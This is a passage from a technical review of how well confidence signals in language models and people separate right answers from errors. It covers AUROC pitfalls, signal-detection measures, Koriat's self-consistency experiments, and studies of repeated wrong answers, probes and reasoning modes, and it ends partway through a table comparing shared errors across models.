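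In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) looked for such reversals in 11,019 answers by the model Stable LM 2 12B to four sets of questions. They compared 35 measures of uncertainty in pairs. In half of the data, one measure beat the other on all four sets in 239 pairs, but in 66 of those pairs the other measure won under some mixture of the four. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers rescaled each measure to have the same distribution on every set. The grading method also mattered. Of 62 reversals in the other half of the data, only 13 held up in the half described above under all three grading methods they tried.

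The type of uncertainty matters as well as the subject. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures on Llama 3.1 8B, first on questions with one source of uncertainty and then on mixtures with questions of other kinds. Three different measures ranked first across the original questions and the three mixtures, and the best score fell from 0.87 on the original questions to 0.79 on the fullest mixture. A ranking of confidence signals from one collection of questions may therefore not hold on another. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) avoids comparing unlike questions by scoring each of its four test sets separately and averaging the results.

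### When agreement both defines the set and serves as the signal

Some results follow from the sorting rule alone. Tan and colleagues sorted errors by whether 15 sampled answers matched the greedy one. They then tested semantic entropy as a signal, computing it from ten answers sampled at the same temperature. If those ten came from the 15 used for sorting, every self-consistent error would have an entropy of zero, so a right answer could tie with such an error but never show more agreement. No model could then score an AUROC above 0.5, and if 80% of the right answers also had an entropy of zero, the AUROC would be 0.40.

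Semantic entropy's low scores on self-consistent errors are therefore partly inevitable. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on agreement inherently fail on these errors. Their experiment can still show how common such errors are and whether other signals detect them any better.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Many studies require right answers to agree but put both kinds of error in the wrong set. In the example with 100 self-consistent errors and 150 scattered ones, consistently right questions and self-consistent errors all have an entropy of zero, while scattered errors all have a higher entropy. The right answers therefore have lower entropy than 60% of the errors and the same entropy as the other 40%. This gives an AUROC of 0.80, which the researcher could have calculated from the group sizes.

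One remedy is to sort the questions with one batch of answers and measure agreement with another, which removes the part of the result that comes from luck. A wrong answer with a probability of 95% may pass the test for a self-consistent error by chance, but ten fresh attempts will include at least one different answer 40% of the time. A wrong answer with a probability of 99.9% will nearly always look perfectly consistent in the second batch too. Even with separate batches, agreement isn't informative about self-consistent errors, because they are defined by agreement.

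For those errors, the researcher needs a different signal, such as stated confidence, P(True) or a probe. Answer probability is a poor substitute because the model samples its answers from those same probabilities. In a multiple-choice test at temperature 1, the share of attempts that choose an option is an estimate of that option's probability. P(True) can also reflect agreement if the researcher first shows the model several of its own answers, as Kadavath and colleagues did in one version of their test.

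### Leaving out the questions in the middle

The two sets leave out the questions that a model gets right only some of the time, which makes confidence look more informative than it would be in ordinary use.

Suppose a model labels each of its answers "sure" or "unsure", and a collection has 1,000 questions:

| Questions | Number | Share labelled "sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 400 | 90% |
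| Right half the time | 400 | 50%, whether or not the attempt is right |
| Always wrong | 200 | 10% |

The AUROC is 0.90 on the two extreme groups alone, but 0.73 on a single attempt at all 1,000 questions. The effect on a user is just as large, since 95% of the answers labelled "sure" are right in the extreme groups, compared with 79% in the full collection.

The drop can occur even if the model judges the middle group correctly. If it answers a question correctly half the time, whether a given attempt succeeds is a matter of chance, so confidence based on the question alone cannot predict the result. Even a model that knew its exact chance of success on all 1,000 questions would have an AUROC of 0.92, not 1.

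Burleigh's data show a similar pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5's AUROC was 0.88 on cases where human graders agreed and 0.62 on cases where they disagreed. Gemini's fell from 0.72 to 0.51, about the level of guessing. This evidence is indirect because human disagreement defined the hard cases and also makes their answer key less certain. Graders disagreed on only 10% of the cases, so leaving those out raised Claude's overall AUROC by 0.02.

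The size of the distortion depends on the share of questions a sorting rule discards, which ranged from under 4% with HACK on TriviaQA to 40% with SliCK. A test of the extremes can still show whether a model's confidence differs between questions it answers reliably and questions it consistently gets wrong. To judge how far to trust the model's confidence on the next question, the researcher also needs the AUROC on the unsorted collection.

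### Allowing for how well the model does the task

AUROC also depends on how good a model is at the task. When a task is easy for a model, most of its right answers rest on strong evidence and its few errors on weak evidence, so confidence separates them easily. Psychologists therefore distinguish metacognitive sensitivity, their term for discrimination, from metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to task performance.

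Their standard measure comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer chooses between two possibilities on noisy evidence. Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative. Its hit rate is the share of positive sentences it calls positive, and its false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it calls positive. Its skill at the task is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

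where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give *z* values of about 1 and −1, so *d*′ is 2. Despite the similar name, this is not Cohen's *d*.

Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings actually seen. An ideal observer here is one whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its choice. The ratio of the two,

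M-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′,

measures efficiency. If *d*′ is 2 and meta-*d*′ is 1.6, the ratio is 0.8, which means that some of the evidence behind the model's choices did not reach its confidence ratings.

Servajean and Servajean calculated M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the", then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first task had 20,000 sentences and the others had 10,000 each. All the M-ratios were between 0.65 and 0.90, so the confidence ratings reflected much, but not all, of the available evidence.

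The correction matters because AUROC also depends on a model's skill at the task. GPT-5's M-ratios were nearly the same on the two tasks (0.86 and 0.87), so the difference between its AUROCs (0.87 on the first and 0.73 on the second) came from its skill at the tasks. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean add that recent work has questioned whether the ratio is fully independent of task skill. They also say that their experiments do not address hallucinations, in which a model presents a false fact with high confidence.

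### The 2026 signal-detection study of factual questions

Most tests of factual knowledge ask open questions, which have many possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that meta-*d*′ has no clear meaning for such questions, because the model does not choose between two possibilities. Researchers can work around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two possibilities, but then *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, and their ratio is close to 1 for any model. An earlier version of Cacioli's study made this mistake. The objection also applies to Dai and Wang, who calculated both quantities from correctness and confidence and reported ratios between 0.62 and 0.92. Their AUROC scores, from 0.74 to 0.88, do not depend on *d*′ or meta-*d*′.

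Cacioli instead used a measure from information theory:

meta-*I* = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness).

*H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The result is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is right. Random data can produce a small positive value, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the average of the shuffled results.

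The study covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. These are the results for TriviaQA at temperature 1:

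| Model | Accuracy | Meta-*I* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 48% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat) | 58% | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63% | 0.15 | 0.76 |

Confidence removed twice as much of the uncertainty for the base version of Llama as for Gemma. If each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, Llama's accuracy would rise by 26 percentage points, to 74%, and Gemma's by 17 points, to 80%. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but hardly changed meta-*I*, except in the base version of Llama.

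Meta-*I* and AUROC ranked the models in the same order on both sets of questions, so in this sample the new measure led to the same conclusions as the old one.

Earlier versions of the study reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Cacioli withdrew this result after finding that the automatic grader often marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. This error affected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Correcting it raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved its meta-*I* from first place to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and meta-*I* went from −1.0 to −0.8 on TriviaQA, which is weak evidence with only four models, and to zero on Natural Questions.

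Grading mistakes are less harmful when they are unrelated to a model's confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that such mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but should leave the ranking of confidence signals unchanged. Cacioli, however, was ranking models, and the grader's mistakes affected some models more than others. Correcting the grader left some of this bias in place. In a further check across seven models, 18% of the answers that the corrected grader still rejected were right, and this rate differed between models.

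Cacioli did not separate self-consistent errors from scattered ones, so the results do not show how confident these models were in errors they would repeat. Dividing by *H* does not correct for the mix of errors. In the earlier example with 600 right answers, 100 self-consistent errors and 150 scattered errors, a model that labels the first two groups "sure" and the third "unsure" has a meta-*I* of 0.44. With only 25 scattered errors, its meta-*I* would be 0.14, and with none it would be zero.

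## Experiments on people: confidence follows agreement, not truth

People are usually more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and some psychologists took this to mean that people can directly sense whether a memory is there. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008) describes an experiment that led Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, to doubt this. Participants saw pairs of opposites from languages they did not know, such as "tuun" and "luk", and guessed which word had which meaning (in this case, "deep" or "shallow"). Although they had nothing to remember, they were right 58% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 54% on guesses they rated as totally wild to 66% on those they thought reasonably likely to be right.

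Koriat then repeated the experiment with many pairs that most people match wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong guesses than in their right ones. Something about the words seems to have drawn most people to one answer and made them more confident in it. In the first experiment that answer was usually right, so people appeared to know when they were right.

### Questions that most people get wrong

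In the 2008 study, Koriat tested whether the same thing happens with general knowledge. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Koriat deliberately included misleading questions, such as whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra.

Koriat sorted the questions after seeing the answers. A question counted as mostly right if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the right answer, and as mostly wrong if at least 28 chose the wrong one. A split that uneven would be unlikely if everyone were guessing.

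| Questions | Number | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 35 | +0.47 | 80% | 67% |
| No clear majority | 57 | +0.04 | 65% | 64% |
| Mostly wrong | 13 | −0.24 | 66% | 70% |

The correlation is a measure called gamma, which pairs each student's right answers with their wrong ones and compares the confidence in each pair, ignoring ties. A gamma of 0.47 means the right answer had the higher confidence in about 74% of the pairs, while −0.24 means it did in only 38%.

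On misleading questions, the minority who answered correctly were on average less confident than the majority who answered incorrectly. The sorting rule does not force this reversal, since the few students who chose Canberra might have been the ones who knew the answer, and so the most confident. The pattern was the same for students who knew more and those who knew less. On the questions that most students got wrong, 23% of answers were right, but mean confidence was 69%.

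After a short break the students answered all the questions again, and they repeated 83% of their answers. Their original confidence was 72.5% in the answers they repeated and 56.4% in those they changed. They were also more likely to repeat an answer if most other students had chosen it. This link between agreement among people and each person's consistency suggested that confidence might come from something inside the individual.

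### Sixteen experiments with the same reversal

*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments, 11 from Koriat's own laboratory and five by other researchers. Each had 20 to 100 participants and 40 to 300 items. Some asked which of two lines was longer or which of two cities was further north, while others tested memory for sentences or asked people to predict what most others would prefer. In all 16, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on items that most participants got right, and the reverse was true on items that most got wrong.

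In two of the experiments, agreement between people does not fully explain the reversal. Participants studied lists of words and then judged whether given words had been on them. They judged misleading words, which were closely related to the studied ones, correctly 56% to 57% of the time. The right answer therefore had a slight majority on average, yet participants were more confident when wrong. Roediger and DeSoto, who ran these experiments, attribute this to the overlap between a misleading word and what people remember of the list.

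Koriat also ran a study with 120 students and five kinds of task. It used 62 items that most people got right and 62 that most got wrong, matched so that the majorities were about equally large. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 on the first set, 0.43 on the second and 0.52 on all the items. The overall AUROC rose to 0.59 when Koriat scored the majority answer as correct whether or not it was true, so confidence was a better guide to what most people would answer than to the truth.

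Those figures compare right and wrong answers within each kind of item. The confidence gap, which compares the two kinds of item, was only 0.2 points here, with mean confidence of 70.0% on the mostly right items and 69.8% on the mostly wrong ones. The gap in the 2008 study was larger, at 5.5 points when right and wrong answers had equal weight, but that study's mostly right questions also had larger majorities. When Koriat compared only questions with similar majorities, the gap fell to 2 points.

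### The self-consistency model

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes an explanation of confidence that doesn't require people to have direct access to the truth. Someone who is unsure of an answer calls several considerations to mind. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, these might include Sydney's fame, its size, or a vague memory of Canberra from the news. Each consideration counts as one vote, and the person chooses the answer with more votes. Their confidence then depends on how strongly the votes agree.

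Koriat compares this to a statistician who draws a conclusion about a population from a small sample and trusts it more if the sample varies little. On this view, a person's confidence reflects how likely they would be to reach the same answer from a fresh set of considerations, although they take it to reflect how likely the answer is to be correct. People with similar experience draw their considerations from largely the same pool, which would explain why a person's confidence rises with the number of others who give the same answer.

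Suppose a person draws seven considerations, and each favours the wrong answer with probability 0.7. The chance that exactly *k* of them favour the wrong answer is

C(7, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(7 − *k*),

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* considerations out of seven.

| Votes for the wrong answer | Chance | Answer given | Share of votes that agree with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.2% | Wrong | 1.00 |
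| 6 | 24.7% | Wrong | 0.86 |
| 5 | 31.8% | Wrong | 0.71 |
| 4 | 22.7% | Wrong | 0.57 |
| 3 | 9.7% | Right | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2.5% | Right | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.4% | Right | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.02% | Right | 1.00 |

The first four rows add up to 87%, so the person gives the wrong answer 87% of the time, with a mean agreement of 0.74. The person gives the right answer the other 13% of the time, with a mean agreement of 0.61. Confidence is therefore higher when the person is wrong, because the right answer usually wins narrowly. The vote is four to three in 77% of the right answer's wins, compared with 26% of the wrong answer's.

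Koriat's own index of consistency is 1 − √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)), where *p̂* is the share of votes for the chosen answer. It ranges from 0.5 to 1 and is also higher for wrong answers (0.61) than for right ones (0.52).

If each consideration instead favours the right answer with probability 0.7, the figures for right and wrong answers swap. Mean agreement over all answers is 0.73 in both cases, so the model predicts no confidence gap between mostly right and mostly wrong questions when their considerations are equally lopsided. The matched items in the 2018 study came close to this prediction.

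### Asking the same person five times

Most of these experiments sorted questions by agreement between people. *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (Koriat, 2011) also sorted them by agreement among each person's own repeated answers, which is closer to how researchers test a language model. In one experiment, 39 students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. In another, 41 students judged which of two shapes had the larger area. Each experiment used 40 pairs, and every student judged every pair five times.

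For each student, a pair was consistently right if the student chose the right answer at least three times out of five, and consistently wrong otherwise. These are the results for the shapes:

| Pairs, sorted separately for each student | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | 74.9% | 66.3% |
| Consistently wrong | 65.8% | 71.6% |

Students were more confident when they gave their usual answer, even if it was wrong. They were slightly more confident in usual answers that were right (74.9%) than in those that were wrong (71.6%). But Koriat did not match the right and wrong answers for consistency, so students could have been more confident in the right ones just because they repeated those answers more consistently.

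The effect appeared in the first of the five rounds, before students could have become surer of their answers by remembering and repeating them. In that round, mean confidence was 75.1% in answers that students would repeat at least twice in the next four rounds, and 68.1% in answers that they would repeat once or never. Repetition also did not seem to make students surer, since mean confidence did not rise over the five rounds.

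Agreement with other people and consistency with oneself each predicted confidence separately. In the experiment with lines, the two effects were about equally large and added together. This fits the self-consistency model if agreement and consistency are both rough measures of how strongly a person's considerations favor one answer, since five answers from one student give only a coarse estimate.

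The reversal also affected how much money people bet. Koriat let 26 students bet up to 10 shekels on each of their answers about shapes. The students bet more on their right answers for pairs that most people get right, but more on their wrong answers for pairs that most people get wrong.

Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual Confidence Judgments Reflect Self-Consistency*, biased people's perception instead of searching for misleading items. In one experiment they showed participants a stimulus that distorted how later ones looked, and in another they changed how often different stimuli appeared. Both changes shifted the participants' answers, and confidence shifted with them, so it tracked self-consistency more closely than accuracy. The participants could judge how reliable their perception was, but they did not notice that it was biased.

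### Objections to the model

The evidence for the voting process is indirect, because nobody observed the considerations. Participants in one study listed an average of only 3.2 reasons per question, but Koriat chose seven as a plausible number, assuming that much of what comes to mind is hard to put into words. The model also gives every consideration the same weight. Other accounts explain the reversal without a vote. For instance, Brewer and Sampaio argue that people trust a memory if it feels familiar or comes with a vivid image, and misleading items can also produce familiarity and vivid images.

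Social pressure could also explain why people in the minority are less confident. The psychologist John Bassili found that people express minority opinions more slowly, and attributed this to their reluctance to disagree with others. Koriat replies that the same slowing occurs when people compare lines, where social pressure is unlikely to matter much. It also occurs when people depart from their own usual answer. A simulation of the voting process also produced it, without any contact between people.

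Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that much of people's apparent overconfidence comes from researchers choosing too many trick questions. The criticism has some merit. When Koriat used randomly selected questions about which of two European countries was larger or had more people, participants were right 79% of the time and confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. That AUROC is the more relevant figure for predicting how well confidence works in daily life. But it can't show whether people sense the truth or only the consistency of their considerations, because the two nearly always point to the same answer on ordinary questions. Misleading questions are useful for testing this because the two point to different answers.

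Correctness seems to have some effect on confidence beyond that of agreement. If confidence depended only on agreement, the majority would be more confident than the minority by the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. In the 2008 study, the difference was 15.8 points when the majority was right and 4.8 when it was wrong, even on questions with similar majorities. In the 2018 study, it was about 7 points and 4 points. Koriat accepts that people may sometimes just know an answer, and mentions a participant who was completely sure of Canberra because he had lived there. Direct knowledge may therefore play some part, but its effect on the confidence gap was small. In the matched 2018 study, majority answers had a mean confidence of 71.7% when right and 70.8% when wrong.

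In the general-knowledge data, Koriat found a positive correlation of 0.69 across questions between the confidence of people who chose the majority answer and the confidence of those who chose the other answer. Some questions made people more confident whichever answer they chose. This contradicts the model, which predicts a strong negative correlation. If people are very confident in the majority answer, most of the considerations probably favor it, so the few who choose the other answer should have low confidence.

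Koriat addressed this by adding a second influence, accessibility, which is how much information a question brings to mind. In the voting model, accessibility could correspond to the number of considerations, with a larger sample giving more confidence. Across questions, the size of the majority alone accounted for 26% of the variation in confidence in the majority answer. Adding confidence in the minority answer, as a stand-in for accessibility, raised this to 66%. However, Koriat added accessibility after seeing the result, and the need for it means that self-consistency alone cannot explain human confidence.

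### What carries over to language models

Applied to language models, the self-consistency model predicts equal confidence in right and wrong answers that are equally consistent. Yax and colleagues report that when language models are trained to predict their own accuracy, their predictions track how consistent their outputs are.

Koriat, however, mainly split questions by agreement between people, while the tests on language models use repeated answers from one model. For people, the two measures largely coincide. In the experiment with shapes, an average of 75% of the other students agreed with an answer if the student who gave it later repeated it at least twice, compared with 49% if the student repeated it once or never. Different language models share few of their self-consistent errors, so sorting questions by agreement between models would miss most of the errors peculiar to one model.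 The 2011 data are the better guide, although they come from judgements of lines and shapes, not from factual questions.

Koriat also used much looser thresholds. A pair could count as consistently wrong for a student with three wrong answers out of five, whereas Tan and colleagues required all 16 answers to be wrong. In the worked example, a person who answered independently each time would be wrong on all 16 attempts only 12% of the time. This would rise to 96% if each consideration favoured the wrong answer with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7. A strict rule therefore selects questions on which nearly all the considerations favour the same wrong answer, and the self-consistency model predicts very high confidence on those questions.

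The reversal cannot appear under such a rule, because the consistently wrong set contains no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. Koriat's questions also had only two choices, so people could not give different wrong answers to the same question. His results are therefore relevant to self-consistent errors like "Sydney", but provide little evidence about a model that invents a different function for STARD10 each time.

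The process behind the answers may also differ. When a language model answers a question repeatedly, each answer is a new sample from its output probabilities. The vote Koriat describes takes place while a person produces a single answer, and repeated sampling does not show whether a language model does anything similar. Language models may have a closer counterpart to accessibility, since their stated confidence also partly follows how famous the subject of a question is.

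## Experiments that use repeated answers and answer probabilities

Koriat's students were nearly as confident in their usual answers when those answers were wrong as when they were right. Tan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a crowdsourced science question set. They measured how well several confidence signals separated right answers from errors on their two matched test sets. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, and those in the other were all scattered.

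### Which signals still work on repeated errors

The table gives the range of AUROC scores over the eight combinations of model and collection. The probe is a small neural network that reads the model's internal activity at the last token of the answer.

| Signal | Scattered errors | Self-consistent errors | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.42 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.19 |
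| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.12 |
| Probe trained on the other collection | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on the same collection | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.10 |

Semantic entropy nearly matched the probes on scattered errors but was no better than guessing on self-consistent ones. Most of that drop follows from the sorting rule, which selects self-consistent errors where the repeated answers show no disagreement for semantic entropy to detect.

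P(True) scored above 0.5 in all eight tests, from 0.53 for Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ to 0.75 for Mistral on TriviaQA. A signal that reflected only the agreement among the 16 answers could not score above 0.5 here. Because 16 answers are only a sample, the right answers might still have had a slightly higher underlying probability than the errors, and P(True) might have reflected that difference. But answer probability measures the difference more directly, and it scored lower than P(True) in six of the eight tests. P(True) therefore seems to contain some information about truth beyond consistency, although it could come from a general sense of which claims are plausible.

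That information has limited practical use. P(True) averaged 0.66 on self-consistent errors, so the error had the higher value in about a third of the pairs. Probes did better, averaging 0.81 when trained on questions from the same collection as the test questions and 0.75 when trained on questions from the other.

### Adding a second model

Tan and colleagues concluded that the answering model's own activity may not be enough to detect these errors. They therefore gave each question and answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's activity, and combined the two scores:

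score = (1 − *λ*) × own probe + *λ* × second model's probe.

They chose the weight *λ* that worked best on separate validation questions. The second model was Llama 3.1 70B when Qwen2.5-14B had written the answers, and Qwen2.5-14B otherwise. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training questions came from the same collection as the test questions, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from the other collection.

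Larger second models helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised the score to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best *λ* was 1, so the answering model's own activity contributed nothing. The larger models probably helped more because they could answer more of the questions correctly.

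Tan and colleagues recommend a second model that is both larger and from a different family. The evidence for a different family is thin, since it improved the AUROC by only about 0.01 at each of the two sizes they tried. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this question with 15 open models from five families, which judged whether fixed claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

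*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate at the original correlation would reduce it to 6.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, shared errors were slightly more common across families than within them. A second model's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than its family.

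### Larger models and reasoning

Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer scattered errors on both TriviaQA and SciQ, but no fewer self-consistent ones. Larger models may settle on a wrong answer to some questions that smaller models answer almost at random. Wrong answer keys could also contribute to this pattern, since they distort the results of better models more. Tan and colleagues do not report checking the keys.

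Comparisons between models of different sizes also mix in many differences in training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by comparing Qwen3 models with themselves, using a setting that makes them write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Switching it on or off doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes, along with two Olmo 3 models that reason and two Gemma 3 models that do not. Each of the eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times at temperature 0.6, for a total of 74,944 answers.

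The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from a model's attempts, are identical. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a problem and *nₐ* of them are answer *a*, this chance is

*C* = Σₐ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

If four of five wrong answers are "12" and the other is "15", *C* is 0.6. The table shows the averages over problems with at least two wrong answers. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro contains questions on many subjects with ten options each.

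| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons. This may be only because reasoning solved the easier problems and left a different set of errors. For the 8B model, for example, 117 MATH-500 problems had at least two wrong answers without reasoning, but only 25 did with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems that had at least two wrong answers in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems, and the figure rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12. Most of these increases were too uncertain individually to rule out zero, so the evidence is that all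 nine were in the same direction. The comparisons also involve only two models, so they amount to fewer than nine independent tests.

Reasoning made errors more repetitive but also much rarer. The share of problems that the Qwen models got right in at most three of eight attempts fell from 37% to 14% on average. A model's pooled confidence gap could shrink with reasoning even as the model becomes more accurate, because repeated errors make up more of the remaining errors. Agreement was still a good signal overall. On MATH-500, its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it.

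Answer probability was a less stable predictor of correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicted correctness from six signals, including agreement, length and the probability of the final answer's tokens. For Qwen3-8B, answer probability had a weight of +0.13 without reasoning and −0.18 with it, so a more probable answer raised the predicted chance of being correct without reasoning but lowered it with reasoning. The weight was negative in both modes for Qwen3-32B, and in both Olmo models. Althoubi suggests that a chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before it writes the answer down, so the final probability mostly reflects how firmly the model was already committed.

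This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it may seem. A negative weight means that answer probability predicts error when the other five signals are held fixed, but it may still predict correctness on its own. Althoubi also gives no margins of error for the weights. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that answer probability means the same thing in every model. Across 280 combinations of method, model and problem set, no way of weighting votes by confidence reliably beat a simple majority vote. The weighted vote chose a different answer only 1.5% of the time.

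Models may be most likely to repeat the same wrong answer on problems they never solve. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B to solve each problem 16 times. On problems of moderate difficulty, it gave mostly right solutions or a variety of wrong ones. On problems it failed in all 16 attempts, it repeatedly gave the same wrong solution. The finding rests on one chart for one model, and any errors remaining in the answer keys would produce the same pattern. The pattern also doesn't seem to apply to all hard problems. In Althoubi's data, two wrong answers by the same model to an AIME problem matched only 26% of the time, even with reasoning on.

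### Unanimous errors and the order of the options

A model may repeat an error only because of how one researcher worded the prompt. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The participants wrote their own prompts and asked each GPQA Diamond or AIME question 50 times at temperature 1. Participants often had the same questions, so Ding could check whether errors recurred under different prompts.

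On several GPQA questions, every participant who asked them got the same wrong answer in all 50 attempts, and this happened with more than one model. GPT-4.1 gave one answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its GPQA results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, every participant found GPT-4.1 at least 80% consistent and right at most 30% of the time. However, often only two or three participants had tested a question, and they may have shared code. Some of the questions also appear to have ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys. Repeated errors were less stable on AIME, where the wrong answers often varied between attempts or were unreadable.

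Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. Ding took 48 questions, with each letter as the right answer 12 times, and asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each question 50 times in the original order and in two random orders. The model's most common answer was the same option text in every order on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for mini. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, although the margins of error overlap with so few questions. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there.

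Newer models seem less affected by the order of options. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four finance collections. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering its options, and made three versions of each change. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across versions. Claude was consistently wrong in 5.3% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 4.4% when the options were reordered, compared with 5.0% and 4.9% when only the reasoning instructions varied. The comparison is rough because one collection had no options to reorder, but it suggests that the position of the options explains few of these errors.

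Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any confidence signal can perform, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives the limit by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly. If its accuracy is *a* and the chance of a lucky guess is *c*, it knows a share *K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) of the answers. A perfect signal ranks known answers above all errors but cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so its highest possible AUROC is

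*K*/*a* + ½(1 − *K*)*c*/*a*.

Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of its usable answers right on GPQA Diamond. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only 18% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The highest possible score is then 0.735, which makes agreement's score of 0.605 look better. This limit applies to single attempts. If a model guesses afresh each time and the experimenter shuffles the options, repeated attempts will remove most lucky guesses from the consistently right set.

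### Do different models repeat the same errors?

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. The "expected" column in this table allows for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
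|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
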